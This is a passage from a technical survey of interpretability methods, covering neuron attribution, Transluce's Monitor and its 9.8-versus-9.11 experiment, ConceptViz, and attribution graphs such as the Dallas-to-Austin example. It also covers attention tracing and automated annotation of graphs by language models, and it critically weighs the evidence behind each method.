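Monitor can rank the neurons in two ways. The first is by activation, as in Neuronpedia's search. The second is by attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to a particular token in the answer. For neuron i with activation aᵢ and output token y, the score is

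sᵢ = aᵢ · ∂ log p(y) / ∂aᵢ

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the log-probability of y changes with the neuron's activation. Multiplying it by the activation gives a rough estimate of how much the log-probability would fall if the activation were zero.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.01, while another has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3. The first ranks higher by activation, but its attribution is 0.08, compared with 0.6 for the second. Switching off the second neuron should multiply the token's probability by about e^(−0.6), or 0.55, while switching off the first would barely change it. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero, which is often wrong in a deep network.

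The choice of token also matters. The answers "9.8" and "9.11" both begin with "9", so asking what contributed to that token doesn't show why Llama prefers one number. Asking about the "11" is more informative, although the score still includes neurons that make any number more likely.

Later work at Transluce addresses both problems. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score each neuron by its effect on the difference between two candidate answers. They also use a method called RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers while it computes the gradient. They then check the selected neurons by setting all the other neurons to their average activation and measuring how much of the behavior remains:

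faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the preference for the right answer, M is the full model, C is the model with only the selected neurons working normally, and ∅ is the model with no neurons working normally. A value of 1 means the selected neurons account for the whole preference. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reach a value close to 1 when the task was to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. This is good evidence that searching individual neurons can work, at least for a simple grammatical choice.

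After ranking the neurons, Monitor applies a relevance filter, which Transluce trained on about 1,000 hand-labeled examples. The filter makes the list much easier to read, but it also reflects the labelers' views about what is worth seeing. If an error is caused by a dull neuron, such as one that responds to decimal points or to the format of the prompt, a filter like this could hide it.

Monitor then groups neurons whose labels have similar embeddings, with a similarity threshold of 0.6. A higher threshold might put "Bible verses" and "chapter numbers in scripture" in separate clusters, while a lower one might merge them with everything about books. A component that Transluce calls the "AI linter", after the programs that flag suspicious code, names each cluster. Because the clusters depend on the labels, Monitor will separate two neurons with the same function if their labels differ enough.

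Finally, the user can steer the model by typing a phrase. Monitor finds neurons with matching labels and strengthens or suppresses them together. Because this is also a label search, the set will include some neurons with misleading labels and leave out some relevant neurons whose labels don't match the phrase.

### The 9.8 and 9.11 experiment

When Transluce's researchers used Monitor to examine why Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.8, they found a cluster about Bible verses. This suggested that Llama might partly process the numbers as verse references and rank 9.11 higher because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

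In a test of the idea on 1,280 comparisons, Llama got 55 percent right at first, only slightly better than guessing. Switching off 500 "bible verse" neurons, about one in 900, raised its score to 76 percent and removed nearly half of its errors. Switching off random neurons changed little.

Transluce's write-up also reports the result of a combined intervention, as 77 percent in one place and 79 percent in another. The two figures differ by about 26 comparisons, and it is unclear from the write-up which is right. If the 1,280 comparisons are independent, a figure near 76 percent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so one extra point would not be meaningful and three would be a modest gain. Either way, nearly all of the improvement came from the Bible neurons.

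The improvement is too large to be luck, and it is much better evidence than a single corrected answer like the one in the berry session. It shows that the neurons Monitor retrieves for "bible verse" interfere with these comparisons. It is much less clear whether they interfere because they represent Bible-related concepts in Llama.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Switching off any active but irrelevant neurons might help. Llama may represent fairly well which number is larger, while many unrelated associations add noise to its answer. The test with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because many of them will be nearly inactive on a question about numbers, and switching off an inactive neuron does nothing. A stronger control would switch off 500 neurons that match the Bible neurons in activation and attribution on these questions but have labels about something unrelated,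 such as cooking. If that also raised accuracy to about 76 percent, the improvement would not depend on the neurons' connection to the Bible.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that models' activations contain information missing from their answers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on numbers written in different notations. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations compared the numbers much more accurately than the models did in their answers, especially for long numbers. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B gave the second number regardless of the values. This bias gives 50 percent accuracy if the larger number comes second half the time, so an intervention that only weakened the bias could look like an improvement in arithmetic.

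The clusters also give some reason for caution. Monitor surfaced some that seem irrelevant to the question, such as one about climbing, but a researcher could have told much the same story about climbing as about the Bible, because American climbers grade routes on a scale where 5.11 is harder than 5.9. The story would also work for software versions and dates. With this many candidates, finding one that fits is weak evidence. A later section covers the larger problem of how tools and users come to favor plausible stories.

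The result may also be overfit, because the researchers found the Bible cluster by studying this mistake and then tested it on comparisons of the same kind. If they also chose the search phrase or the number of neurons by looking at accuracy on those comparisons, 76 percent is probably too high. Testing on new number pairs and differently worded questions would show how much of the gain remains.

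If the Bible explanation is right, switching off the neurons should help with pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, where verse order and decimal order disagree, and do little for 9.2 and 9.7, where they agree. It should also make Llama worse at identifying which of two verses comes later. These specific predictions could be tested, whereas an overall accuracy figure can't distinguish the Bible explanation from a general reduction in noise.

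*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the same kind of error to tokenization. Models often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", so a model that compares the last tokens will rank 9.11 higher because 11 is greater than 9. The Bible explanation can still hold, since verse numbers are one place where a model would learn to treat the part after the separator as a whole number. But the Bible would then be one source of the error among several, and Llama could make the error without any Bible neurons.

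Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, traced the same Llama model's mistake on 9.8 and 9.11 to a different place, the attention heads in layer 10. Llama got the question wrong in a question-and-answer format and right in a plainer one. Copying the output of those heads from a correct run into a failing run fixed the answer. If the format alone can reverse the answer, Transluce's 55 percent baseline depends partly on how its researchers phrased the question.

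Sandoval's more detailed claims need much better evidence. The main test repeated one question 1,000 times with randomness turned off, which is barely more informative than asking it once. Sandoval tried five number pairs. Only two produced the error, and the repair worked on one of those two. The paper also treats a rising probability of the token "9" as a sign that Llama is becoming more likely to answer 9.8, although 9.11 starts with the same token. The appendix's prompt for the working format contains the "Q:" and "A:" markers of the format that supposedly always fails.

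Verse numbering is a reasonable guess about one of several influences on Llama's answer, and the experiment gives it some support. Transluce acknowledges that Monitor leaves users to come up with hypotheses. The tool made this one easy to think of and quick to try, but the researchers still had to decide which clusters to take seriously and which controls to run.

### Starting from a concept

ConceptViz (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a tool from Zhejiang University, lets a user name a concept and search for features that represent it. It uses Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma 2 2B features described above. The tool compares the query with every label and recommends layers that have many of the closest matches. It then displays one layer's features as a map, placing features with similar labels close together and naming each region after its most distinctive words.

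In one demonstration, a user typed "plant". GPT-4o suggested a longer query, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture", and the user adopted it because it matched more labels. More matches don't necessarily mean a better query, because machine-written labels often begin with phrases like "words related to", and a query in the same style may score higher whatever it is about.

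The search led to feature 983 in layer 4, labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". To check such labels, ConceptViz ranks sample passages by how strongly the feature fires and by how closely each passage matches the label, then plots one ranking against the other. A passage that ranks high on activation but low on similarity suggests that the label is incomplete. One such passage used "plant" to mean a factory. The user concluded that the feature mainly responds to the word "plant", though it is also associated with botany.

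The user then strengthened the feature while the model continued a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden, and the continuation mentioned more plants. This is a weak test because a garden is already full of plants. A sentence about a car factory would have been better for showing which meaning of "plant" the feature promotes.

In a second demonstration, the user's own examples were more useful. Two features seemed to represent superheroes, and both responded to names like Superman and Batman. When the user tried other names, one of the two also responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. That feature seems to represent characters from entertainment franchises, which the user would not have learned from its position on the map or from a typed search.

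Li and colleagues also asked 12 computer science students to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explore a topic of their own. The students rated every part of ConceptViz above 4 out of 5 on average. But the study had no comparison group using another tool, and Li and colleagues report ratings and comments rather than how often the students found the right feature. The results therefore show that the students liked ConceptViz, but not whether it helped them find features more accurately.

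Some researchers prefer to browse without a query. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) arrange the features of a small model, SmolLM2, into nested clusters that a user can open one level at a time. They report that browsing this way turns up rare concepts that are hard to find by searching. The clusters come from the labels, though, so a mislabeled feature will be in the wrong cluster.

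ConceptViz is useful when users already know which concept to look for, since they can type a word such as "superheroes" to see how Gemma represents it. Monitor starts from the model's mistake, which helps when users don't know what to search for. Someone who wants to know why Llama compares 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly, for example, would probably never think of searching for Bible verses.

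## Reading an attribution graph by hand

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce an answer, which a list of features from a search doesn't show. Most of the graph's nodes are features that were active on one prompt, and the number on each edge measures how much one node contributed to another.

### Building the graph

In an ordinary language model, one feature's contribution to another is hard to measure because the MLP layers between them are nonlinear, so doubling an input doesn't necessarily double the output. *Circuit Tracing* replaces those layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads the activations at one layer and helps approximate the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

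When Anthropic's researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model with the imitation, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50 percent of test prompts. They chose prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80 percent probability, so very predictable words didn't inflate the figure.

To graph a particular prompt, researchers correct the copy in two ways. At every layer and token, they add an "error node", which is the difference between the real MLP output and the imitated one. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalization factors (which rescale the activations) at their values on that prompt. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

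After this, only multiplication by constants and addition remain between one feature's output and the next feature's input. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t), where w(s→t) = dₛᵀ J eₜ

Here aₛ is the source's activation, dₛ is the direction it writes to, eₜ is the direction the target reads from, and J combines all the frozen routes between the two. If the source writes to several layers, w is a sum of such terms, one for each layer. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges,

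hₜ = Σₛ A(s→t)

and the target fires if hₜ is above its threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.8 to it. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives edges of 2.0 and 2.4, so the input to "say Austin" is 4.4. If its threshold is 3, it fires. Switching off "Texas" would leave 2.4 and switching off "say a capital" would leave 2.0, so "say Austin" fires only when both are active. A real feature has many more incoming edges, including some from error nodes and the words of the prompt.

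The edges are exact for the frozen copy, but as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, they leave out any effect a feature has on the attention patterns.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software removes the least influential parts of the graph. It first scales the edges into each node so that their absolute values add up to 1. In the example, "Texas" gets a share of 2.0/4.4, or 45 percent. If "say Austin" in turn has a 60 percent share of the input to the answer, the influence of "Texas" by that route is 0.45 × 0.60, or 0.27. With the scaled edges in a matrix N, the sum over routes of every length is

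N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the answer, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the edges, and reduces the share of the behavior that the graph explains by about 20 percent. The scaling ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, so a node that worked against the answer can rank as high as one that supported it.

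A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Its size depends heavily on the pruning threshold, which Anthropic's researchers describe as an arbitrary choice. On one prompt about an acronym, a threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, the default of 0.8 left 55, and 0.7 left 27. The completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph still accounts for, was 0.87, 0.70 and 0.58 at those three thresholds.

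### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might use a memorized association between Dallas and Austin. Outside researchers don't have access to Haiku's weights, but they can generate an attribution graph for the same prompt on Google's Gemma 2 2B in Neuronpedia's browser interface.

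The researcher has already made one important choice by picking this prompt, which needs two facts and has a one-word answer. The researcher also chooses where to trace back from. The *circuit-tracer* library starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95 percent of the probability. A researcher can instead trace the difference between two tokens, such as "Austin" and "Dallas", to find out why the model gave one a higher probability than the other. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces back from the score of a probe for some concept, so the graph explains what the model represents instead of what it writes next.

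The browser has four panes. The first shows the whole pruned graph. When the researcher clicks on the "Austin" output, the second pane lists the nodes that contributed most to it. When the researcher opens one of these, the third pane shows the passages on which that feature fires and the tokens it promotes, with a space to type a label. The researcher then does the same for that feature's inputs, working back toward the words of the prompt. If a node seems important, the researcher can pin it to the fourth pane, which draws the pinned nodes as a smaller diagram.

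The user can start from Neuronpedia's machine-written labels. Anthropic's researchers sometimes started from automatic labels too, but reported in March 2025 that human labels were generally more reliable in their experience with the labeling tools of the time. People also make mistakes. When the same researchers studied how Haiku adds numbers, they thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the error by running every two-digit addition problem and seeing exactly where the feature fired, an exhaustive check that isn't possible for a feature about refusing requests.

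The *circuit-tracer* paper links to a finished Gemma graph with just 26 pinned nodes. They are the answer, the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and 22 features. Nineteen of the features are in five supernodes:

| Supernode | Features | Layers | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 5 | 1 to 15 | "capital" |
| State | 2 | 0 and 6 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | 4 to 20 | "Dallas" |
| Capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | 7 to 21 | "is" |
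| Preposition followed by place name | 2 | 18 and 19 | "is" |

One feature in layer 20 appears twice in this graph because it fires on both "Dallas" and the final "is". The annotator put the first appearance in the Texas group and left the second ungrouped, which makes sense if the question is what Gemma infers from the word "Dallas". Someone interested in all the information about Texas might have grouped both, and suppressing that larger group would be a different experiment.

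### Deciding which features are the same

Researchers need supernodes partly because transcoder features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so a researcher who wants to discuss a single "say during" step has to assemble it from several features.

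Which features belong together depends on the question. In the acronym prompt, about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's initial "D" mattered for the acronym. In a study of how Haiku distinguishes digital signals from digital marketing, those three features might need to stay separate. The researchers' "Michael Jordan" group also includes a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on the basketball player's name, because it seemed to have the same role as the others on the Michael Jordan prompt.

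They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar output directions or similar connections, but no automatic method could handle the range of groups they needed. Newer software such as *ADAG* (2026) forms and describes groups automatically, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relied on human experts to turn the computed graph into the final circuit.

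The researcher also decides when to stop, without a score to go by. Haiku's Dallas graph has both a route through Texas and a shortcut straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". A researcher who stopped after finding the route through Texas would conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps and miss the memorized association between the two cities.

Published diagrams are even more selective than the pruned graphs. Anthropic's researchers deliberately leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that only mark the prompt as a math problem. They didn't measure how much of the behavior their simplified diagrams account for, and they left readers to judge whether the supernodes are coherent. A good completeness score for the pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that the few boxes most people see explain the behavior.

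### Testing the Texas step

The graph describes the frozen copy, so the researcher has to check the graph by intervening on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues did this on Haiku by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activations. Neuronpedia added a similar function to its browser in August 2025. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates it on the Dallas prompt.

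| Model | Supernode suppressed | Expected if the graph is right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Dallas | Texas features weaken; "say a capital" features don't | As expected, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Haiku | Capital | "Say a capital" features weaken; Texas features don't | As expected |
| Haiku | Say a capital | The answer is no longer a capital | Haiku gives other kinds of completions |
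| Gemma | Capital | Information about the state remains | Gemma answers "Texas" |
| Gemma | Texas | A capital, but not Austin | Gemma answers "Albany" |

"Albany" alone would be modest evidence, because the capital of any other state would have fit equally well. The two Gemma results are more convincing together, because general disruption would be unlikely to produce both. One intervention removed the capital and kept the state, and the other removed the state and kept the idea of a capital.

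A stricter test is to replace the Texas step and predict the new answer. The *circuit-tracer* researchers graphed a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 percent to 9 percent. "Sacramento" rose from below 4 percent to 30 percent and became the most likely answer. The same kind of swap worked on Haiku.

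This is good evidence that the features carry information about the state, but a factor of ten is a very strong intervention and might simply make Gemma more likely to write anything Californian. The second most likely token after the change was "San", at 11 percent, which is probably the start of San Francisco or San Diego. A useful control would be a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the features stand for the state in Gemma's calculation, the same swap should produce "Los Angeles", not "Sacramento".

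Some parts of the method make agreement with the graph more likely. The researcher usually holds activations fixed over a range of layers. Within that range, the direct effects match the graph's predictions by construction, so they don't test the graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers also tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which these problems affect less. They also settled their labels and groups before measuring the results, so they couldn't rearrange a supernode afterwards to make a prediction hold.

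An intervention can also suggest an explanation that a second intervention contradicts. Haiku normally answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself (9 + 9 ends in 8). If so, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Haiku answered 91, so the explanation is probably wrong.

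Across many pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the later feature of switching off the earlier one, so the graph is a good guide to which experiments to run. One layer after a change, the frozen copy's response was also fairly close to the original model's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew a lot over further layers. Long chains of influence are therefore much less trustworthy than single edges.

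### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In many of the other cases, the important part of the computation was in something the graph doesn't represent.

The largest gap in these graphs is that they don't explain attention. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which is correct but nearly useless, because freezing the attention patterns removes the information about how Haiku picked out that word. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku correctly chooses option B for the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" in the prompt but doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies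 the method to an image generator and also leaves attention patterns unexplained.

Error nodes are another obstacle because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher tracing back can't go past them. When Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The researchers could see features related to refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them.

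The replacement score measures how serious this is by calculating the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that travels only through non-error nodes. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a set of ordinary transcoders that each imitate a single layer. Their completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Completeness gives credit for each node whose inputs are mostly explained, while the replacement score excludes any route that contains an error node. The replacement score is therefore more useful for tracing an answer all the way back to the prompt.

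Better transcoders have helped only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes the transcoder's total number of active features but lets the number in each layer vary. Averaged over 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with giving each layer the same number.

A graph built from all of the model's own neurons has no error nodes, but it has far too many neurons to read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only the most active neurons and compared the resulting graphs with transcoder graphs that had similar numbers of active units, on 30 prompts. At practical sizes, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but another common type of transcoder did not. Training a transcoder is therefore not always worth the effort.

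The graph also shows only features that fired, but sometimes a model's behavior is explained by a feature that didn't fire. For example, Haiku's features for familiar people suppress its "can't answer" features. To find out why Haiku invents facts about someone, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features didn't fire, but the graph omits those features. Anthropic's researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", which required them to suspect beforehand that familiarity mattered.

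Finally, the transcoder can compute the right output in a different way from the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across layers in the original model, the graph leaves out that process.

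### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to explain the attention patterns. An attention head decides how much information to move between two positions by computing a score

S = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the list of activations at the receiving position, x_k is the list at the position that might supply information, and W is a fixed matrix. An SAE can rewrite both lists as sums of features. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for each pair of features,

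S = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms for offsets and errors

where fᵢ and gⱼ are the activations at the two positions and the d's are the features' directions. A researcher can sort the pairs by size and read the largest ones. Fifty active features at each position would already give 2,500 pairs.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the largest pairs indicated that the relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only where those heads used them to compute attention. Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and gave typical names for aunts instead.

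The method also corrected a wrong guess. The researchers expected Haiku to check the statement that a banana is yellow by recalling the color of bananas and comparing it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another set when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the heads' input changed Haiku's answer from yes to no. Results like this are especially valuable because the researchers can't have read their own expectations into the graph.

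In exchange, the researchers gave up some of the original method's simplicity. They used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, so the edges that pass through MLP layers are no longer exactly linear. Positions also compete for a head's attention, and the researcher still has to search by hand for whatever kept the head from attending elsewhere. Error nodes remain a problem too. In the multiple-choice case, the researchers identified features that mark the correct answer but couldn't fully trace how Haiku computed them.

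The attention graphs that Neuronpedia added in April 2026 use a different method, developed by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which replaces the attention layers as well as the MLP layers with sparse features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) had tried this on a two-layer model and recovered the mechanism for repeating an earlier sequence, but the model was too limited to show much else. Neuronpedia's version works on Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, attention features appear as triangles, and selecting one lists the features and pairs of features that contributed most to where it attends. Lin and colleagues introduced these graphs with the Dallas prompt, but their announcement doesn't include an intervention to test the new nodes.

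Another option is to retrain the model so that it uses less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2 and examined ten pruned graphs. To account for 90 percent of the attention behind an edge, a researcher needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the ordinary model. The graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

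### The August 2025 review

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, reviewed the method in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. By then users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and several groups had written their own versions of the software. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that these versions reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. Gemma's Dallas graph, for example, had both the Texas step and the shortcut. They also found that the graphs were generally sensible, with some missing pieces and some parts that nobody could interpret. The mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

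Some features were hard to explain. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a larger number, and found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. Models seemed to rhyme with "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a dedicated "-ent" feature. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the models really work this way or the transcoder had split a single rhyming feature.

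Addition provides more direct evidence that transcoders can break up a model's internal structure. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show a large table of special cases. Both descriptions can give the right sums, but a researcher who had only the graph would probably never think of the helix.

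The reviewers also tried fine-tuning a transcoder to make the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The measured difference fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement whose predictions are closer to the model's therefore doesn't necessarily give a more complete graph.

They recommended using the graphs to form hypotheses and testing these with interventions and other methods, and they listed automating the grouping and testing as an open problem. They also stressed that each graph covers only one prompt. The Dallas graph can show how Gemma got to "Austin" in that sentence, but not how it stores state capitals in general. To learn that, a researcher would have to compare graphs for many cities and find what they have in common. In November 2025, the *circuit-tracer* paper still described combining graphs this way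 as an unsolved problem.

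## Letting a language model group and describe the graph

A researcher can take one or two hours to fully annotate one attribution graph. At that rate, a thousand graphs would take one person six months to a year, so several groups have tried to automate the step of sorting features into supernodes and naming them.

Their methods differ mainly in the evidence they use to group features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have a language model sort short descriptions of the features. *ADAG* groups neurons that have similar causes and effects. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) tests the features on a set of prompts and groups those that react similarly. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) let agents search the graph for the answer to a typed question.

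| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | One pruned graph, with example passages for each feature | Named groups of features | Writing the grouping rules, checking and testing the groups |
| *ADAG* | A set of related prompts and the outputs to explain | Groups of neurons, with descriptions of their causes and effects | Choosing the prompts and the number of groups, interpreting the results |
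| Birardi | One graph and a list of concepts | Groups with a role and a short name | Vetting the concepts, setting the thresholds |
| Tan and colleagues | A graph and a question in ordinary language | An answer | Writing the task instructions, asking the question, judging the answer |

### Sorting descriptions

Patel and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B and used GPT-5 mini for all the annotation. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five activating examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then grouped the descriptions in three passes. It first proposed named groups for the 50 features that most influenced the answer. Next, it took the remaining features in batches of 50 and put each into an existing group, a new group or no group. Finally, it merged equivalent groups, moved misplaced features and dropped groups that seemed irrelevant.

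In every pass, GPT-5 mini also received the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. Its instructions set rules for many choices that a human annotator makes case by case. It must group features that promote a concept separately from features that represent it, and it must nearly always leave features about grammar ungrouped. On the Dallas prompt, it might put features for neighboring Southern states in one group and features for Texas in another.

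This costs about 5 cents for a graph pruned to between 40 and 80 features, and about 60 cents for one with 585.

The method produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, which were split evenly between US states and countries. In two of the other three, GPT-5 mini left the relevant feature ungrouped, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such feature. Switching the groups off lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling their activations raised it, even on prompts Gemma had originally got wrong.

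This is an easy case, though, because GPT-5 mini has learned that Dallas is in Texas and could guess which group to look for before reading any descriptions. The instructions do require group names to come from the descriptions, and the steering results suggest that the features matter. But the 97 percent figure is weak evidence about prompts where nobody knows the intermediate step beforehand.

The method also depends on having units that are easy to describe. On the same 100 prompts, it grouped 60 percent of the transcoder features but only 22 percent of Gemma's raw neurons. For the prompt about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons.

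### Comparing the groups with people's

Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated for *circuit-tracer*. A language model wrote a new description of every group, including those made by people, so the comparison tests only how people grouped the features, not the names they chose.

A scoring model then took two tests. In feature detection, it had to pick from ten feature descriptions the one that belonged to the group. In text detection, it had to pick from ten passages the five that activated features in the group.

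| Who grouped the features | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 4.9 |
| Model, given the top 50 | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 4.0 |
| Model, given the top 200 | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 11.6 |
| Model, given all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

GPT-5 mini and the human annotators roughly tie on text detection. GPT-5 mini's large lead on feature detection is much less impressive than it looks, because it formed its groups by sorting feature descriptions, which is nearly the same task as the test, which measures whether the descriptions in a group go together. The human annotators could see the graph and weren't trying to make those descriptions match.

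The wrong options in each test also favor the model, because they come from features left out of the groups. The model's feature detection score hardly changes between the top 50 and the top 200, then jumps to 93.4 percent when the model sorts the whole graph. At that point it has probably grouped most of the related features, so the ungrouped ones are easy to rule out. People grouped only about 34 features out of several hundred. The features they left out very likely include some that would fit their groups well, and the scorer loses a point whenever it picks one of those.

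The results were similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-5 mini as the judge, so they probably aren't just due to GPT-5 mini rating its own writing higher. But changing the judge doesn't fix either of these problems.

Researchers want clusters of components that "jointly implement higher-level mechanisms" (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). Features can share a role without having similar descriptions, like the "synergy" feature and the others in Anthropic's "Michael Jordan" group. Such a group would tend to lose points on feature detection even if the human annotator was right about the mechanism.

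The human groups were not always better. On one prompt about the season after spring, the model produced a group called "say summer", while the human annotation had a vaguer cluster about seasons and times of year.

### High scores without an explanation

Patel and colleagues' results on about 200 addition prompts give the clearest evidence that the scores miss something important. Earlier work on attribution graphs found that models add using two parallel routes, one that computes the exact last digit and one that estimates the rough size of the sum. An annotation that explains Gemma's addition should therefore name steps like these.

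The model named an arithmetic mechanism in only 12 of its 1,885 group descriptions. About 65 percent of the descriptions named surface features of the text, such as "plus sign", and another 29 percent named a number for Gemma to output. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87 percent on feature detection and 70 percent on text detection.

Groups that explain almost nothing about how Gemma adds scored about 20 points higher on feature detection than the human groups in the main comparison. The prompts were different, so this comparison is rough, but feature detection still seems to be a poor measure of explanatory value. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

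The method fails here partly because it ignores each feature's layer and position and all the edges between features. Another reason is that the five example passages are ordinary text, which is unlikely to show what an addition feature does. Anthropic's researchers could learn this only by running every two-digit sum.

### Grouping by causes and effects

*ADAG* uses the causal information that a list of descriptions leaves out. For each neuron on each prompt, it computes two lists, which together it calls an attribution profile:

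inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ and outputⱼ = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the embedding of token i in the prompt, and yⱼ is the model's raw score for a possible next token j. The input list estimates how much each prompt token contributed to the activation. The output list estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each possible next token.

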